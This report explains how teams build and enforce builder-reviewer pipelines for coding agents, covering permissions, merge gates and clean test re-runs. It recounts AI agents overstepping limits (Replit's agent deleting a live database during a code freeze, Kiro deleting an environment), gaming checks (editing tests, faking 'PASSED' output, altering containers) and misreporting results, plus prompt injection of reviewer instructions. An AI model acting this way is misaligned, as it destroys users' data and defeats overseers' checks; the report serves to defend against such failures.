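The other parties can run a test themselves. Sion and April's reviewer uses tests, and Anthropic's evaluator comes close by clicking through the running application as a user would. The evaluator grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and fails it if any of these scores is below the threshold.

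A reviewer that repairs a fault directly saves time but becomes a second builder, as Sion and April put it, with a builder's incentives, and nobody independent has checked its repair. The repair may also break working code, a risk covered in the section on reviewing finished code.

The builder needs some information about the fault to repair it. Sion and April's reviewer sends back the shortest sequence of steps that reproduces the problem, what happened and which guarantee it violated. Here, the steps would be a timed-out payment, a new login and a retry, and the result would be two transactions. The reviewer doesn't share its test code or propose a fix.

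The reviewer shows the builder a single failing case rather than all its tests, because the builder could fit its code to the tests, as agents did with visible tests in SpecBench. A rejection with no details would reveal even less about the tests, but the builder would have to guess what was wrong. The builder could still patch only the case it was shown, so the reviewer reruns all its tests on the repaired version.

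Block's coach is more directive. On a small calculator service, it reported that the code ignored a rounding setting and did not enforce encrypted connections, then listed the changes to make. Block also tried withholding the coach's feedback while building a program for browsing code history. Over four rounds, the player kept finding things to improve and claimed to have tested everything, but the finished program couldn't load the files it was meant to display. With feedback, the program worked. Block ran each version only once, and the comparison doesn't show whether a list of fixes works better than a failing case.

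### Repairs, repeat reviews and disputes

The builder ties the label to the customer instead of the login session, and the reviewer tests the new version. Designers set different limits on how often this cycle may repeat. Block typically allows ten turns, Sion and April allowed three, and rp1's *Builder-Reviewer Agents*, a small tool modelled on Block's, allows one retry before turning to the user.

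More rounds give the builder more chances to get the code right, but they cost money and give the reviewer more chances to report faults that aren't there. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes an experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false positives by 62% and lowered overall performance. Reviewing repaired code is somewhat different, since the reviewer has something new to check. Later versions aren't always better, though. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds on web page designs and regularly preferred a design from a middle round to the final one.

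Systems differ in whether the reviewer sees the previous round. Block starts both agents with a fresh context each turn, so an earlier verdict can't bias the coach. Cloudflare gives its coordinator the previous review and the status of every finding, so it can close the findings the author has fixed and keep the rest open. A reviewer with a dozen findings on a payment service would probably need such a record. It could keep the record and still run its tests in a fresh context.

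The fault may remain when the review rounds run out. UT Austin teaches students that "the cap does not certify", and that unresolved disagreements should go to a person. Sion and April's report would list the guarantee as violated. In Macedo's collection, 74% of the recipes named their possible endings, such as success, blocked or exhausted, which makes it harder to mistake an exhausted budget for finished work.

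The reviewer can also be wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judge that correct code fails its requirements. A builder that must obey every finding could therefore damage good code. UT Austin's procedure requires the builder to answer each finding exactly once, by changing the code, investigating, acknowledging the point or pushing back with evidence. In one example, the reviewer says that no test covers two customers who share a user number. The builder names an existing test that covers this case, and the reviewer checks this in the next round.

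The right to object proved useful in Sion and April's study, where a builder rejected a batch of failures because it said the reviewer's tests were crashing. The builder was correct, as the researchers' harness had called every test without its arguments. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 reviewer tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. The builder did not change its code, and no builder in the study damaged a correct program in response to a bad test.

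An automatic gate that required every test from the two-phase reviewer to pass would have done worse, blocking a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Even after the researchers ran the tests properly, it would have done so in eight runs, although fewer than 1% of the tests were false oracles. One bad test is enough to block a change, so when a reviewer writes many tests, even a low error rate can block correct programs. Sion and April conclude that people need to see which tests the builder disputes and why, instead of a single verdict.

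Cloudflare's rules for disputes assume that a human developer is replying. If the developer answers "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved. If the developer disagrees, the coordinator reads the reasons and either accepts them or argues back. The first rule would be unsafe if a builder agent were replying, because the agent could use it to dismiss any finding about its own work.

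### The report and the decision

By the second review, the payment service handles a new login correctly. Sion and April's report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It also states how the reviewer checked the requirement and how strong the evidence is, for instance how many test sequences the reviewer ran and what share of planted faults the tests caught. The report gives no overall score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different evidence into one number.

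The retry requirement might still be only partly verified, because some simultaneous retries have not been tested. The report ends with a recommendation based on the contract's thresholds. The person can accept the risk, wait for a better test environment or send the work back.

Sion and April leave people to judge whether the specification captures what the business wants and whether real conditions will match the assumptions behind the tests, because checking code against its specification can't settle either question. If a customer is charged twice after release, for example, the team adds the circumstances to the contract as a new guarantee or an open question. The study produced no such reports, and it is not yet known whether they would help people make better decisions than ordinary test results do.

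Other designs involve people less. Block's coach ends a run by approving the work, and Cloudflare's coordinator can approve a change. Of the recipes Macedo classified, 36% included human approval, mostly before changes to live systems or before destructive, financial or external actions.

### What the companies report about their own systems

Cloudflare has published the most detailed figures. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, its system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, or about $3.25 per change including repeat reviews. Engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of changes.

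These figures measure volume and cost, not accuracy. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy", but doesn't say how many of the 159,103 findings were right or how many faults the reviewers missed. The low override rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because the system leans towards approval and developers can dismiss findings without an override. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but the figures in its own table work out to nearly 9% for the code quality reviewer.

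Cloudflare saves money by matching the review to the risk. A change of up to ten lines usually gets one general reviewer and a coordinator, at an average of 20 cents. A change of more than 100 lines, or any change to files whose names suggest security, gets all the specialists, at $1.68. But size is a crude guide to risk. A single altered line could tie the payment label to the wrong thing, and if the file's name didn't suggest security, the change would get the lightest review. Anthropic reports that its own Code Review caught a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the login checks of a live service.

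Code Review is slower and more expensive than Cloudflare's system, at about 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per review. Anthropic says 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%, and that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults, and engineers may ignore wrong findings without marking them. Nobody has run the two systems on the same changes, so it isn't clear what the extra money buys.

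Cloudflare says its reviewers can see that a change alters how a service replies to other programs, but can't confirm that everyone responsible for those programs has adapted. They also struggle with faults that depend on exact timing, such as one caused by two payment retries arriving at the same moment, because these are hard to see by reading a change.

Block compared its pair of agents with five other coding tools on one small program. Block's own testers gave the pair 5 out of 5 for completeness and gave Goose, the company's ordinary coding agent, 4.5. The pair took about three hours and Goose took about seven minutes. Some of the other tools ran on different models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the reviewer contributed.

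Rajasekaran's comparison has a similar weakness. He asked both a single agent and the full harness to build a video game maker, and the harness cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player, while the harness produced a game he could play. But the harness also included a planner, which had expanded his one-sentence request into 16 features, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reviewer alone.

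He later removed parts of the harness one at a time and moved to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer became an unnecessary expense on tasks this model could do reliably alone, but it was still worth its cost on harder ones. When he asked for a music studio that runs in a browser, the reviewer found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound.

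## How are the limits on each agent enforced?

Sion and April's reviewer may read the builder's code but not edit it. A team could write that rule into the reviewer's prompt, or it could give the reviewer a credential (a password or access token) that only allows reading. The prompt makes the model less likely to edit the code. With the read-only credential, the server that holds the code rejects every edit the reviewer sends. In a trial covered in the next section, a read-only reviewer tried to write and failed.

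Models follow most instructions, so a team can rely on a prompt for months without noticing how it differs from an enforced limit. But if a limit exists only in the prompt, nothing else stops a model that ignores it, and some agents in ImpossibleBench edited the tests despite instructions not to.

### A code freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people make software by describing what they want, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. The app was for members of SaaStr, a community for software businesses that Lemkin runs. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

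The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr, but Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because the app used one database for both experiments and real records. SaaStr's team hadn't realised this. The agent could therefore run a destructive command on the live data without anyone's approval.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did so himself. The agent may have been guessing, since SaaStr says it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

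Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separate databases address the deletion more directly because they remove the access that made it possible.

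Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, and those changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, so the user still has to read the warnings. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing deletes the column's data.

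The restriction covers the database that Replit manages. Some apps use an outside database instead and store its password in the project's secrets. An agent that could use that password would presumably have whatever access it gives.

### What the server checks

To change a project's shared code, the harness sends a request and a credential to the server that hosts the code. The server identifies the account behind the credential, checks whether that account may perform that action on that project, and then carries out or refuses the request. Clark and Wilson's 1987 model worked in much the same way, with a list of who could run which programs on which records.

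This check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. It blocks a forbidden action even if the builder has concluded that the rule doesn't apply, or has followed malicious instructions hidden in a document it read, an attack known as prompt injection.

A harness can block commands too, but its limits are easier to get around if the builder can run any program on the same machine. For example, it might block the usual command for deleting files but still run a script the builder wrote that deletes them another way. A limit is more secure when it is enforced by a server that the agent can't alter.

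For the payment service, a team might create four identities, each with its own account:

| Identity | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Read the project, change its own branch, open a pull request | Approve, merge, record official test results |
| Reviewer | Read the project, comment, approve or reject | Change the code, merge |
| Test runner | Run the required tests and record the results | Change the code, approve |
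| Payments lead (a person) | Approve changes to sensitive files, merge | Edit the log |

A branch is a separate line of work within a project. The builder works on its own branch, while the main branch holds the version that the company releases. The team protects the main branch by configuring the server to reject direct changes and accept only pull requests that pass the gate, which is usually a set of required approvals and checks. The server should accept test results only from the test runner's account, because otherwise the builder could record a pass itself.

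Each agent's credential should be narrow and short-lived. The builder's might cover one branch of the payment project for one hour. If it ends up in a log file, anyone who finds it the next day can't use it. During that hour, the narrow scope keeps a mistaken or misled builder away from the main branch and the company's other projects.

A team can assign owners to the files that need the most protection, and the server then requires one of those people to approve any change. The payment code is an obvious candidate. The test runner's settings, the reviewer's instructions and the file that lists the owners are too, because changing any of these three could weaken later checks.

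An approval should apply to one commit, which is a saved version of the project. Git, the standard software for tracking code, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so changing a single character produces a different identifier. If an approval covered the whole pull request, the builder could get harmless code approved and then add unreviewed code before the merge.

Finally, the server needs a log of pushes, approvals, merges and permission changes, stored where neither agent can edit it. AC-5 similarly keeps the staff who administer access away from the audit records. The log lets a person find out which account made a bad change and who approved it, but it can't prevent the merge.

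### The merge rule

For the latest commit in a pull request, c, the rule is:

**Merge(c) is allowed only if Tests(c) AND Review(c) AND Owners(c)**

- Tests(c) is true if the test runner has recorded a pass for every required test on commit c.
- Review(c) is true if an authorised reviewer has approved commit c, and that reviewer is neither the builder nor the person who requested the work.
- Owners(c) is true if, for every sensitive file that the pull request changes, an owner other than the builder or the requester has approved commit c. If it changes no sensitive files, the condition is automatically true.

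Suppose a developer asks the builder to work on the payment service, and the payments lead owns both the payment code and the test runner's settings.

| Change | Tests(c) | Review(c) | Owners(c) | Server's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder ties the payment label to the customer. The reviewer and the payments lead approve that commit. | True | True | True | Allow |
| After those approvals, the builder adds a commit that charges the card before storing the label. | True | False | False | Refuse |
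| In another pull request, the builder edits the test settings to skip the new-login test. Only the reviewer approves. | True | True | False | Refuse |

In the second change, the tests still pass because none of them simulates a crash between charging the card and storing the label. The server rejects the new commit because both approvals were for the earlier one. It would also reject a commit that only corrected a spelling mistake, and the reviewer would have to look again.

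The third change passes every test that runs, because the settings now leave out the test that might fail. The reviewer has missed this, and the server doesn't detect the trick either. But the server can detect that the pull request changes a file the payments lead owns and that the payments lead hasn't approved it.

The main branch may also change while a pull request waits. Two changes can each pass their tests and still fail together, for instance if one renames a function that the other uses. To guard against this, a team can require the builder to update its branch from main before merging. That creates a new commit, which needs its own test results and approvals. On a busy project, this means repeating many tests and reviews.

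### GitHub's rules for its coding agent

GitHub, where many teams host their code, sells both a builder and a reviewer under the name Copilot. The builder is Copilot cloud agent and the reviewer is Copilot code review. GitHub places these limits on the builder:

- Only people with write access to a project can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else.
- It can push changes to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of a pull request where somebody has asked for its help. The project's branch protections and required checks apply to it.
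- It cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. A person must review and merge the work.

GitHub also restricts the agent's internet access, since an agent that reads private code could leak it. To make prompt injection harder, GitHub removes hidden text from user input before the agent sees it. If an attacker misleads the agent in some other way, the agent is still limited to one branch.

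The agent signs its commits so others can confirm that it made them and that nobody has altered them since. Each commit links to the session log and names as co-author the developer who requested the work.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the developer who asked Copilot for a change doesn't count towards the number a project requires, so somebody else has to approve it. Otherwise, one person could ask the agent for a harmful change, approve it and merge it, even though the project's rules called for a second person. GitHub applies the same rule to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, by attributing the work to whoever created the automation. The rule has an effect only if the project requires approvals.

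GitHub also controls when its workflows run on the agent's code. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs when something happens in a project, for example to test the code after each push or to release a new version. Some workflows have access to secrets, such as the password for the live system, or can change the project.

These permissions could let the builder get around its own limits. If a workflow with access to the live system's password runs the builder's self-tests, those tests might be able to read the password too. The builder could also edit the workflow file.

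By default, no GitHub Actions workflow runs on Copilot coding agent's changes until a person with write access clicks a button to approve it. GitHub tells that person to check changes to workflow files especially carefully. GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, according to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*.

The wait delays work because nobody knows whether those tests pass until someone clicks to run them. Administrators can turn off the requirement, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the project or reach its secrets. A team that wants faster tests could remove secrets and write permissions from every workflow that runs on a pull request before turning off the requirement.

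### When Copilot's approval counts

GitHub Copilot's reviewer could previously only comment on pull requests, and its comments did not count towards a project's required approvals. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that the reviewer could also approve them, and that administrators could let its approvals count.

The feature is in public preview and off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't count towards the requirement. A company can block approvals across all its projects or let individual organisations and projects decide. A project's administrators can also limit which files Copilot can approve changes to, for example by allowing documentation but not payment code.

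If someone pushes a new commit, Copilot's approval lapses, as a person's would. GitHub says Copilot doesn't automatically review the new version unless the team has set it to.

On a project that requires one approval, a developer could now write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it. The author and the approver would still be separate, but no other person would have read the code.

It isn't clear whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot's coding agent wrote the change. GitHub's announcement makes no exception for such changes, and because the reviewer has its own account, a rule against approving your own pull request wouldn't necessarily stop it. GitHub (2026) had also announced on 27 August that the reviewer would fully review the coding agent's pull requests, which had previously received more limited automatic reviews. But GitHub's safeguards for the coding agent require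 a person to review and merge its work. They prohibit the agent from approving its own pull request and don't mention approval by Copilot's reviewer.

Whether Copilot's approval counts matters most on projects that require only one approval. If it counts there, the person who requested the work could merge it after Copilot approved it, with no second person involved, even though the rule against counting the requester's own approval would still apply. A team that wants to guarantee a second person is involved could keep Copilot's approvals off, or require two approvals so that Copilot's is never enough alone.

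### Where enforced limits fall short

A server can check that two accounts took part, but not whether they represent independent judgements. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes setting up an automation to approve low-risk pull requests, including those created by other automations. GitHub refused the approvals because all of Cursor's automations used the same account.

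A reply suggested connecting the user's personal GitHub account, so that pull requests would appear under the user's name while approvals still came from Cursor's account. GitHub would allow that, but its records would attribute the agent's work to a person. The other suggestion, a separate app for approvals, would keep the agents' identities distinct. With either workaround, the same model could still write and approve the change, and the same person could control both accounts.

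Administrators can also change the rules or make exceptions to them. Some need this power for urgent fixes, as with Cloudflare's "break glass" override. But if a builder runs under an administrator's credential, it may be able to switch off a check instead of passing it. Agents therefore shouldn't hold administrator credentials, and when a person makes an exception, someone else should review it afterwards.

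A December 2025 disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows what can happen when an agent's permissions are too broad. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a system for 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of the report. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the Financial Times, the AI tools had operator-level permissions and no mandatory peer review.

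Amazon disputes much of this. It says the cause was user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It also says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

Amazon has not denied that AI tools were involved, but it told the Financial Times that their involvement was a "coincidence", according to Gizmodo. It is unclear from the reports exactly what Kiro did, but Amazon blames faulty access controls. One of its remedies was mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is a form of separation of duties. The agent still matters, because an agent with too much access can delete a system faster than a person might, and possibly without the hesitation that would make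 a person ask first.

A builder may also be able to edit its reviewer's instructions. Copilot code review reads its instructions from project files on the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way for developers to try out new instructions before merging them. But a builder that can change the branch could add an instruction to ignore the payment code, and the reviewer would receive it while reviewing the same change.

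The builder could weaken the review without intending any harm, for example by shortening a long instruction file and removing the instruction to check for repeated payments. Copilot also reads general files such as AGENTS.md, which describe a project to coding agents, and a builder might have good reason to update them. Under Sion and April's managerial independence, the loop that drives the builder must not configure the reviewer, but this arrangement allows it. Requiring a human owner to approve changes to the instruction files would help, as long as the owner notices what was removed.

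The code that enforces permissions can itself be faulty. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) used a Claude model to review five short files, most of them about what agents may do, from open-source agent projects. The review listed 49 possible defects. In one, the software recorded permission for a single session as permanent, so a user who allowed a dangerous command in one session might also have allowed it in later ones.

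Another finding was that Goose, Block's coding agent, relied on a language model to judge whether an action would only read data, with no fixed rule to catch the model's mistakes. A limit like this has the same weakness as an instruction in a prompt, since it depends on a model getting the answer right.

Kwon's study is too small to show how common such defects are, and its figures are inconsistent, because the four categories meant to cover all 49 findings add up to only 41. An engineer who read the files independently also noticed one of the problems, error handling so broad that it could hide failures, but did not list the permanent permission or the missing fixed rule. The findings are best read as examples of what to look for. A team can test for a permanent permission by granting one, ending the session and checking whether the agent still has it.

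Even with perfect permissions, every party can follow the rules and still be wrong. The builder and the reviewer might both misread the specification as tying the payment label to the login session, and no required test might exist to catch the mistake. If the payments lead then approves after a quick look, all three conditions of the merge rule are met and the server allows the merge. Hasty approval is a growing risk as people review less of what agents write.

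## What does it take to re-run a check properly?

The merge rule accepts test results only from the test runner's account, because a builder's message that all tests passed is just a claim. More than a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained an unfaithful claim. A test result becomes evidence when a process the builder can't influence runs the tests and records what happened. Anyone who doubts the record can repeat the run.

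Macedo ranks checks on five levels. An exact comparison of outputs is at the top, because software can decide the result without anyone's opinion, and a model's judgement is fourth. Half of the 50 published recipes relied mainly on top-level checks and 22% on a model's judgement. But even an exact comparison can mislead if someone ran it on the wrong version of the code or on a machine the builder had altered.

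### From a commit to a recorded result

For each commit of the payment service, the test runner should do the following, in this order:

1. Fetch the exact commit by its identifier. A branch name isn't enough, because the builder may have pushed again since the reviewer looked.
2. Build a clean environment. This is usually a new container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the software the project needs. Nothing that the builder installed or left running carries over.
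3. Copy in the required tests and their settings from a source that the builder cannot change, such as the protected main branch. Doing this after fetching the commit overwrites any altered versions in it.
4. Run the tests, with a time limit.
5. Count how many tests passed, failed and were skipped, and compare the total with the list of tests that should have run.
6. Record the exit status, a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means that it finished without an error.
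7. Store the counts and exit status with the commit's identifier and the versions of the tests and the environment, where neither agent can edit them.

The test runner can run the builder's self-tests too, but it should report them separately.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong without some of these steps. It revises SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that gives agents programming tasks from real projects and grades their changes with hidden tests. The original harness ran those tests in the container where the agent had just worked. To demonstrate the weakness, the researchers wrote a scripted agent that got full marks without editing any source code. It replaced the program that runs Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

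Some real agents also altered their containers. When they couldn't download a fix, they changed the stored copies of outside libraries or supplied a fabricated version. None of this appeared in the project's list of changes. The revised harness saves the agent's changes to the project, applies them to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there. If the trick is part of those changes, the harness copies it too, so somebody still has to read them.

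Leftover files can spoil a result even when no agent is trying to cheat. Some agents set their changes aside with Git and then restored them, which left behind compiled files from the old code. Python used those files, so the tests ran on the old code instead of the agent's new code.

Counting the tests matters because a run that reports no failures may not have run any tests. On small test files, one testing tool started up to 128 parallel processes and crashed with the message "no tests ran". Elsewhere in the original harness, the program that read the test results lost some failures, which affected 47 tasks. A harness that only looked for reported failures could have accepted either result.

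### Passed, failed or could not be run

The test runner needs three possible outcomes. A commit passes if every required test passed and the exit status was zero. It fails if a required test ran and the code gave the wrong result. In every other case, the outcome is "could not be run", for example because the container did not build, the time limit expired, or a required test was missing or skipped.

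A commit gets through the gate only if its tests pass, but tests that fail and tests that can't run need different repairs. If a test shows that a retry charges the customer twice, the builder should fix the payment code. If the test database never started, somebody should fix the environment, and a builder told only that the tests "failed" might damage working code while looking for a fault that isn't there. Running the same tests on the main branch helps to find the cause. If they run there but not on the new commit, the change probably caused the problem.

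Environments fail often enough to affect the results of a re-run. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to build automatic checks for agents' work, ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The reference solutions failed the tests on 22 tasks, 10 more tasks produced no verdict, and one environment did not build. The researchers excluded all 33 as set-up failures. Counting them as ordinary failures would have marked the reference solutions wrong on half the tasks.

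### When a failed review looks like a clean one

A reviewer agent's run needs the same care. If a reviewer reports no problems, it may have read the whole change and found nothing, or it may have received only the first page. Xu and Chen studied this in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), using OpenTerminalAgent, a program that runs coding agents from several companies behind one interface. After one agent finishes working on a user's instruction, an agent from another company reviews its answer. The review is advisory and can't change the answer.

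Xu and Chen count a review as complete only if it meets a six-part contract, which the harness checks:

| Part of the contract | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate allowance | The reviewer uses a different provider's subscription from the builder's | Mistaking a second call on the same allowance for one with its own budget |
| Limited lifetime | The review stops at its deadline or when somebody cancels it | Losing track of reviews that hang or stop early |
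| Restricted abilities | The reviewer has no way to write to the project | A review that changes the code |
| Complete input | The reviewer receives all of the material | A clean verdict on a fragment |
| Usable result | The reviewer returns a readable verdict, or the harness names the type of failure | Counting a crash as "no problems found" |
| Lasting record | The harness stores evidence about each attempt | Being unable to tell later which reviews a defect affected |

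Their own harness broke the contract in three ways, each of which let it count a failed review as complete.

The earliest defect found was partial input. Later tests with simulated reviewers cut off a 300,000-character input after 1%, 50% or 99% of the text, or one character before the end. The old version accepted a clean verdict in all four cases, for both simulated Claude and simulated Codex reviewers. The repaired version reports that delivery failed.

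The harness also ignored a cancellation that came after it had read the reviewer's output but before the operating system had finished cleaning up the reviewer's process. It now checks for cancellation until it accepts the verdict.

The third defect was that the harness counted a review as complete even if the reviewer exited with an error after writing a well-formed verdict. Xu and Chen discovered this after they had begun a formal study of when a team can skip reviews. They had not recorded the exit status of each attempt, so they couldn't tell whether the defect had affected any of the 25 observations they had collected or the two that were pending. They set all 27 aside and started again, and by 7 October 2026 they had eight new observations. Another audit found that selecting a model in the settings did not prove which model had run, so the harness now also records the model that each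 tool reports.

Xu and Chen had earlier run a small pilot to see how often such reviews find anything important. Of 23 attempts, 20 produced both a complete answer and a complete review. In eight of those 20 (40%), the reviewer raised a point that would substantially improve the answer, such as a correction to a false technical claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19.1% to 63.9%, so the true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five to more than three in five.

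A single Claude Opus 5 agent, not a person, made those judgements. It labelled each turn once, without being told which model had written what. Claude had also been either the builder or the reviewer in every pair. Codex made material points about six of Claude's ten answers, and Claude made them about two of Codex's ten. Simple favouritism towards Claude would have pushed the numbers the other way, so it doesn't explain the difference, but the tasks also differed between the two groups. An agent wrote all the tasks, which involved only reading and analysing one codebase. The pilot didn't measure whether the reviews led to better software.

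In separate trials, Xu and Chen asked each reviewer to write files in five temporary projects. Claude Code ran without writing tools and changed nothing. Codex ran in read-only mode and tried to write in all five trials, but every attempt failed. Codex's records didn't include a reason, so it isn't certain which mechanism blocked the attempts. Five trials per tool are also too few to rule out an occasional successful write.

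Xu develops OpenTerminalAgent, whose source code is not public, and may benefit if people adopt it. The failures are still believable, partly because they don't make the product look good. The repaired versions passed the simulated tests, but those tests cover only the failures Xu and Chen thought to simulate.

### Would the test notice a fault?

A complete run in a clean container is useless if the test would pass whatever the code did. The simplest way to find out is to run the test on the code before and after the change. If the builder has fixed retries after a new login, the retry test should fail on the old commit and pass on the new one. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, calls this a fail-to-pass test. It also uses pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both versions and show that the change hasn't broken something that used to work.

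*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) applied this check to real bugs in 200 web applications, using an AI agent to test each application in a browser. Over three runs, the tests for the bugs passed 0.2% of the time on the faulty versions and 99.8% of the time on the repaired ones, so the results were stable even though using an agent might have made them erratic.

The person or agent reading the result should also look at why the test failed on the old code. For the payment service, the failure should show two charges. If the test failed because it called a function that the old version didn't have, it would pass as soon as the builder added any function with that name.

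Running a test before and after a change shows that it notices one fault. Mutation testing, also called mutation analysis, tries many. Each altered copy of the program, called a mutant, contains one small deliberate error, and the tests catch it if at least one of them fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them, and the score leaves these equivalent mutants out:

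**Mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)**

Suppose a team makes seven mutants of the payment service. At first the team has only the obvious test, which sends the same request twice in a row and expects a single charge. It then adds separate tests for a retry after a new login, after a crash and after a refund.

| Deliberate error | Obvious test only | With three more tests |
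|---|---|---|
| Charges without looking up the label | Caught | Caught |
| Never stores the label | Caught | Caught |
| Ties the label to the login session | Missed | Caught |
| Stores the label after charging the card | Missed | Caught |
| Deletes the label when it refunds a payment | Missed | Caught |
| Lets two retries look up the label at the same moment | Missed | Missed |
| Requires an amount of at least 1p instead of more than 0p | Equivalent | Equivalent |

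The last mutant is equivalent because the service handles only whole pence, so it is excluded from the total. The obvious test scores 2 ÷ (7 − 1), or 33%, and the four tests together score 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. The team can use the one non-equivalent mutant that survived to decide what to test next.

A score of 83% depends on which mutants somebody made, so it doesn't mean that the code is 83% likely to be correct. A tool that only swaps plus and minus signs, for example, would never produce a mutant that ties the label to the login session. Mutation testing also can't reveal missing code, such as handling for partial refunds, because it only alters code that the builder wrote.

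### A reviewer that accepts no reported figures

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much mutation testing adds to a set of tests. The benchmark asks agents to program video game rules, such as how a character climbs steps. The researchers used agents to build each task and its automatic judge. For 36 of the tasks, they compared judges that had not yet been checked against mutants with the repaired versions. The unchecked judges accepted 127 of 666 mutants, which exposed 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. Repairing the judges changed only three results, all from pass to fail, across nine models that each ran in two harnesses. Most of the missing checks therefore hadn't affected these agents' results.

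What the judge observed mattered more. A judge that checked only the end of each game missed 35% of the mutants, because a character can break a rule on the way to a valid finish. For the same reason, a payment test should check every charge, not just the final balance. A service that charges twice and then refunds one payment ends with the right balance, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in between. A judge that used only the one scenario visible to the builder missed 76% of the mutants.

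Before a task could enter the benchmark, a separate review agent had to check it. Its instructions told it to "take no reading reported by the construction side on trust". It received only the standard for accepting a task and didn't see the builders' manual or reasoning. It then had to obtain every figure itself:

- It reran the correct solution, a deliberately naive one and all the mutants in every test case, using the regular containers.
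- It also ran a second correct solution, written differently, to check that the judge didn't insist on one way of writing the code.
- It compared its results with the builders' record case by case, and any disagreement sent the task back.
- It checked that three runs of the same solution gave identical results.

The rule was a response to reported figures that had differed from measured ones "more than once in this project", according to the instructions, though Che and colleagues don't give a count. The review agent could only recommend a verdict, and people made the final decision. Of about 200 ideas, 122 passed construction and the agent's review, and people admitted 72.

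For the payment service, the reviewer would ignore the builder's statement that its tests scored 83%. It would fetch the commit, regenerate the mutants and calculate the score. If it got 67%, it would report the difference as a finding, even if the team considered 67% good enough.

### Do results stay the same on a second run?

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) re-ran 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and uses test results to choose between its versions. Each evaluation was the result of one version on one task. They ran each one three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor.

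Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave different verdicts across repeated runs with four processors, and both involved the same task. The shortage of processing power changed the majority verdict only in those two cases. The best version in the archive was still the best, and the full system still ranked above two simplified variants.

In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new runs disagreed with the archived verdict. Nine of these involved tests that fetched a web page, which the new, isolated containers couldn't reach. Another seven followed a change to the official list of required tests. The researchers couldn't explain the last seven, which disappeared when they repeated the runs on a second machine. In a further comparison, rebuilding the containers from newer images changed 16 majority verdicts. Nobody could investigate such changes without a record of the test and environment versions.

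The archive's conclusions still held partly because the scores weren't close. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so a handful of changed verdicts couldn't reverse the order. But at a gate, each verdict applies to one pull request, so a single wrong one can block good code or let a fault through.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a stricter environment rejects correct code. Closing the network stops tests from depending on outside websites, but some projects download libraries during testing. Of the 59 accepted changes whose set-up this affected, none was rejected with the network closed. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 5%, so the study couldn't rule out the 3% it had set out to detect.

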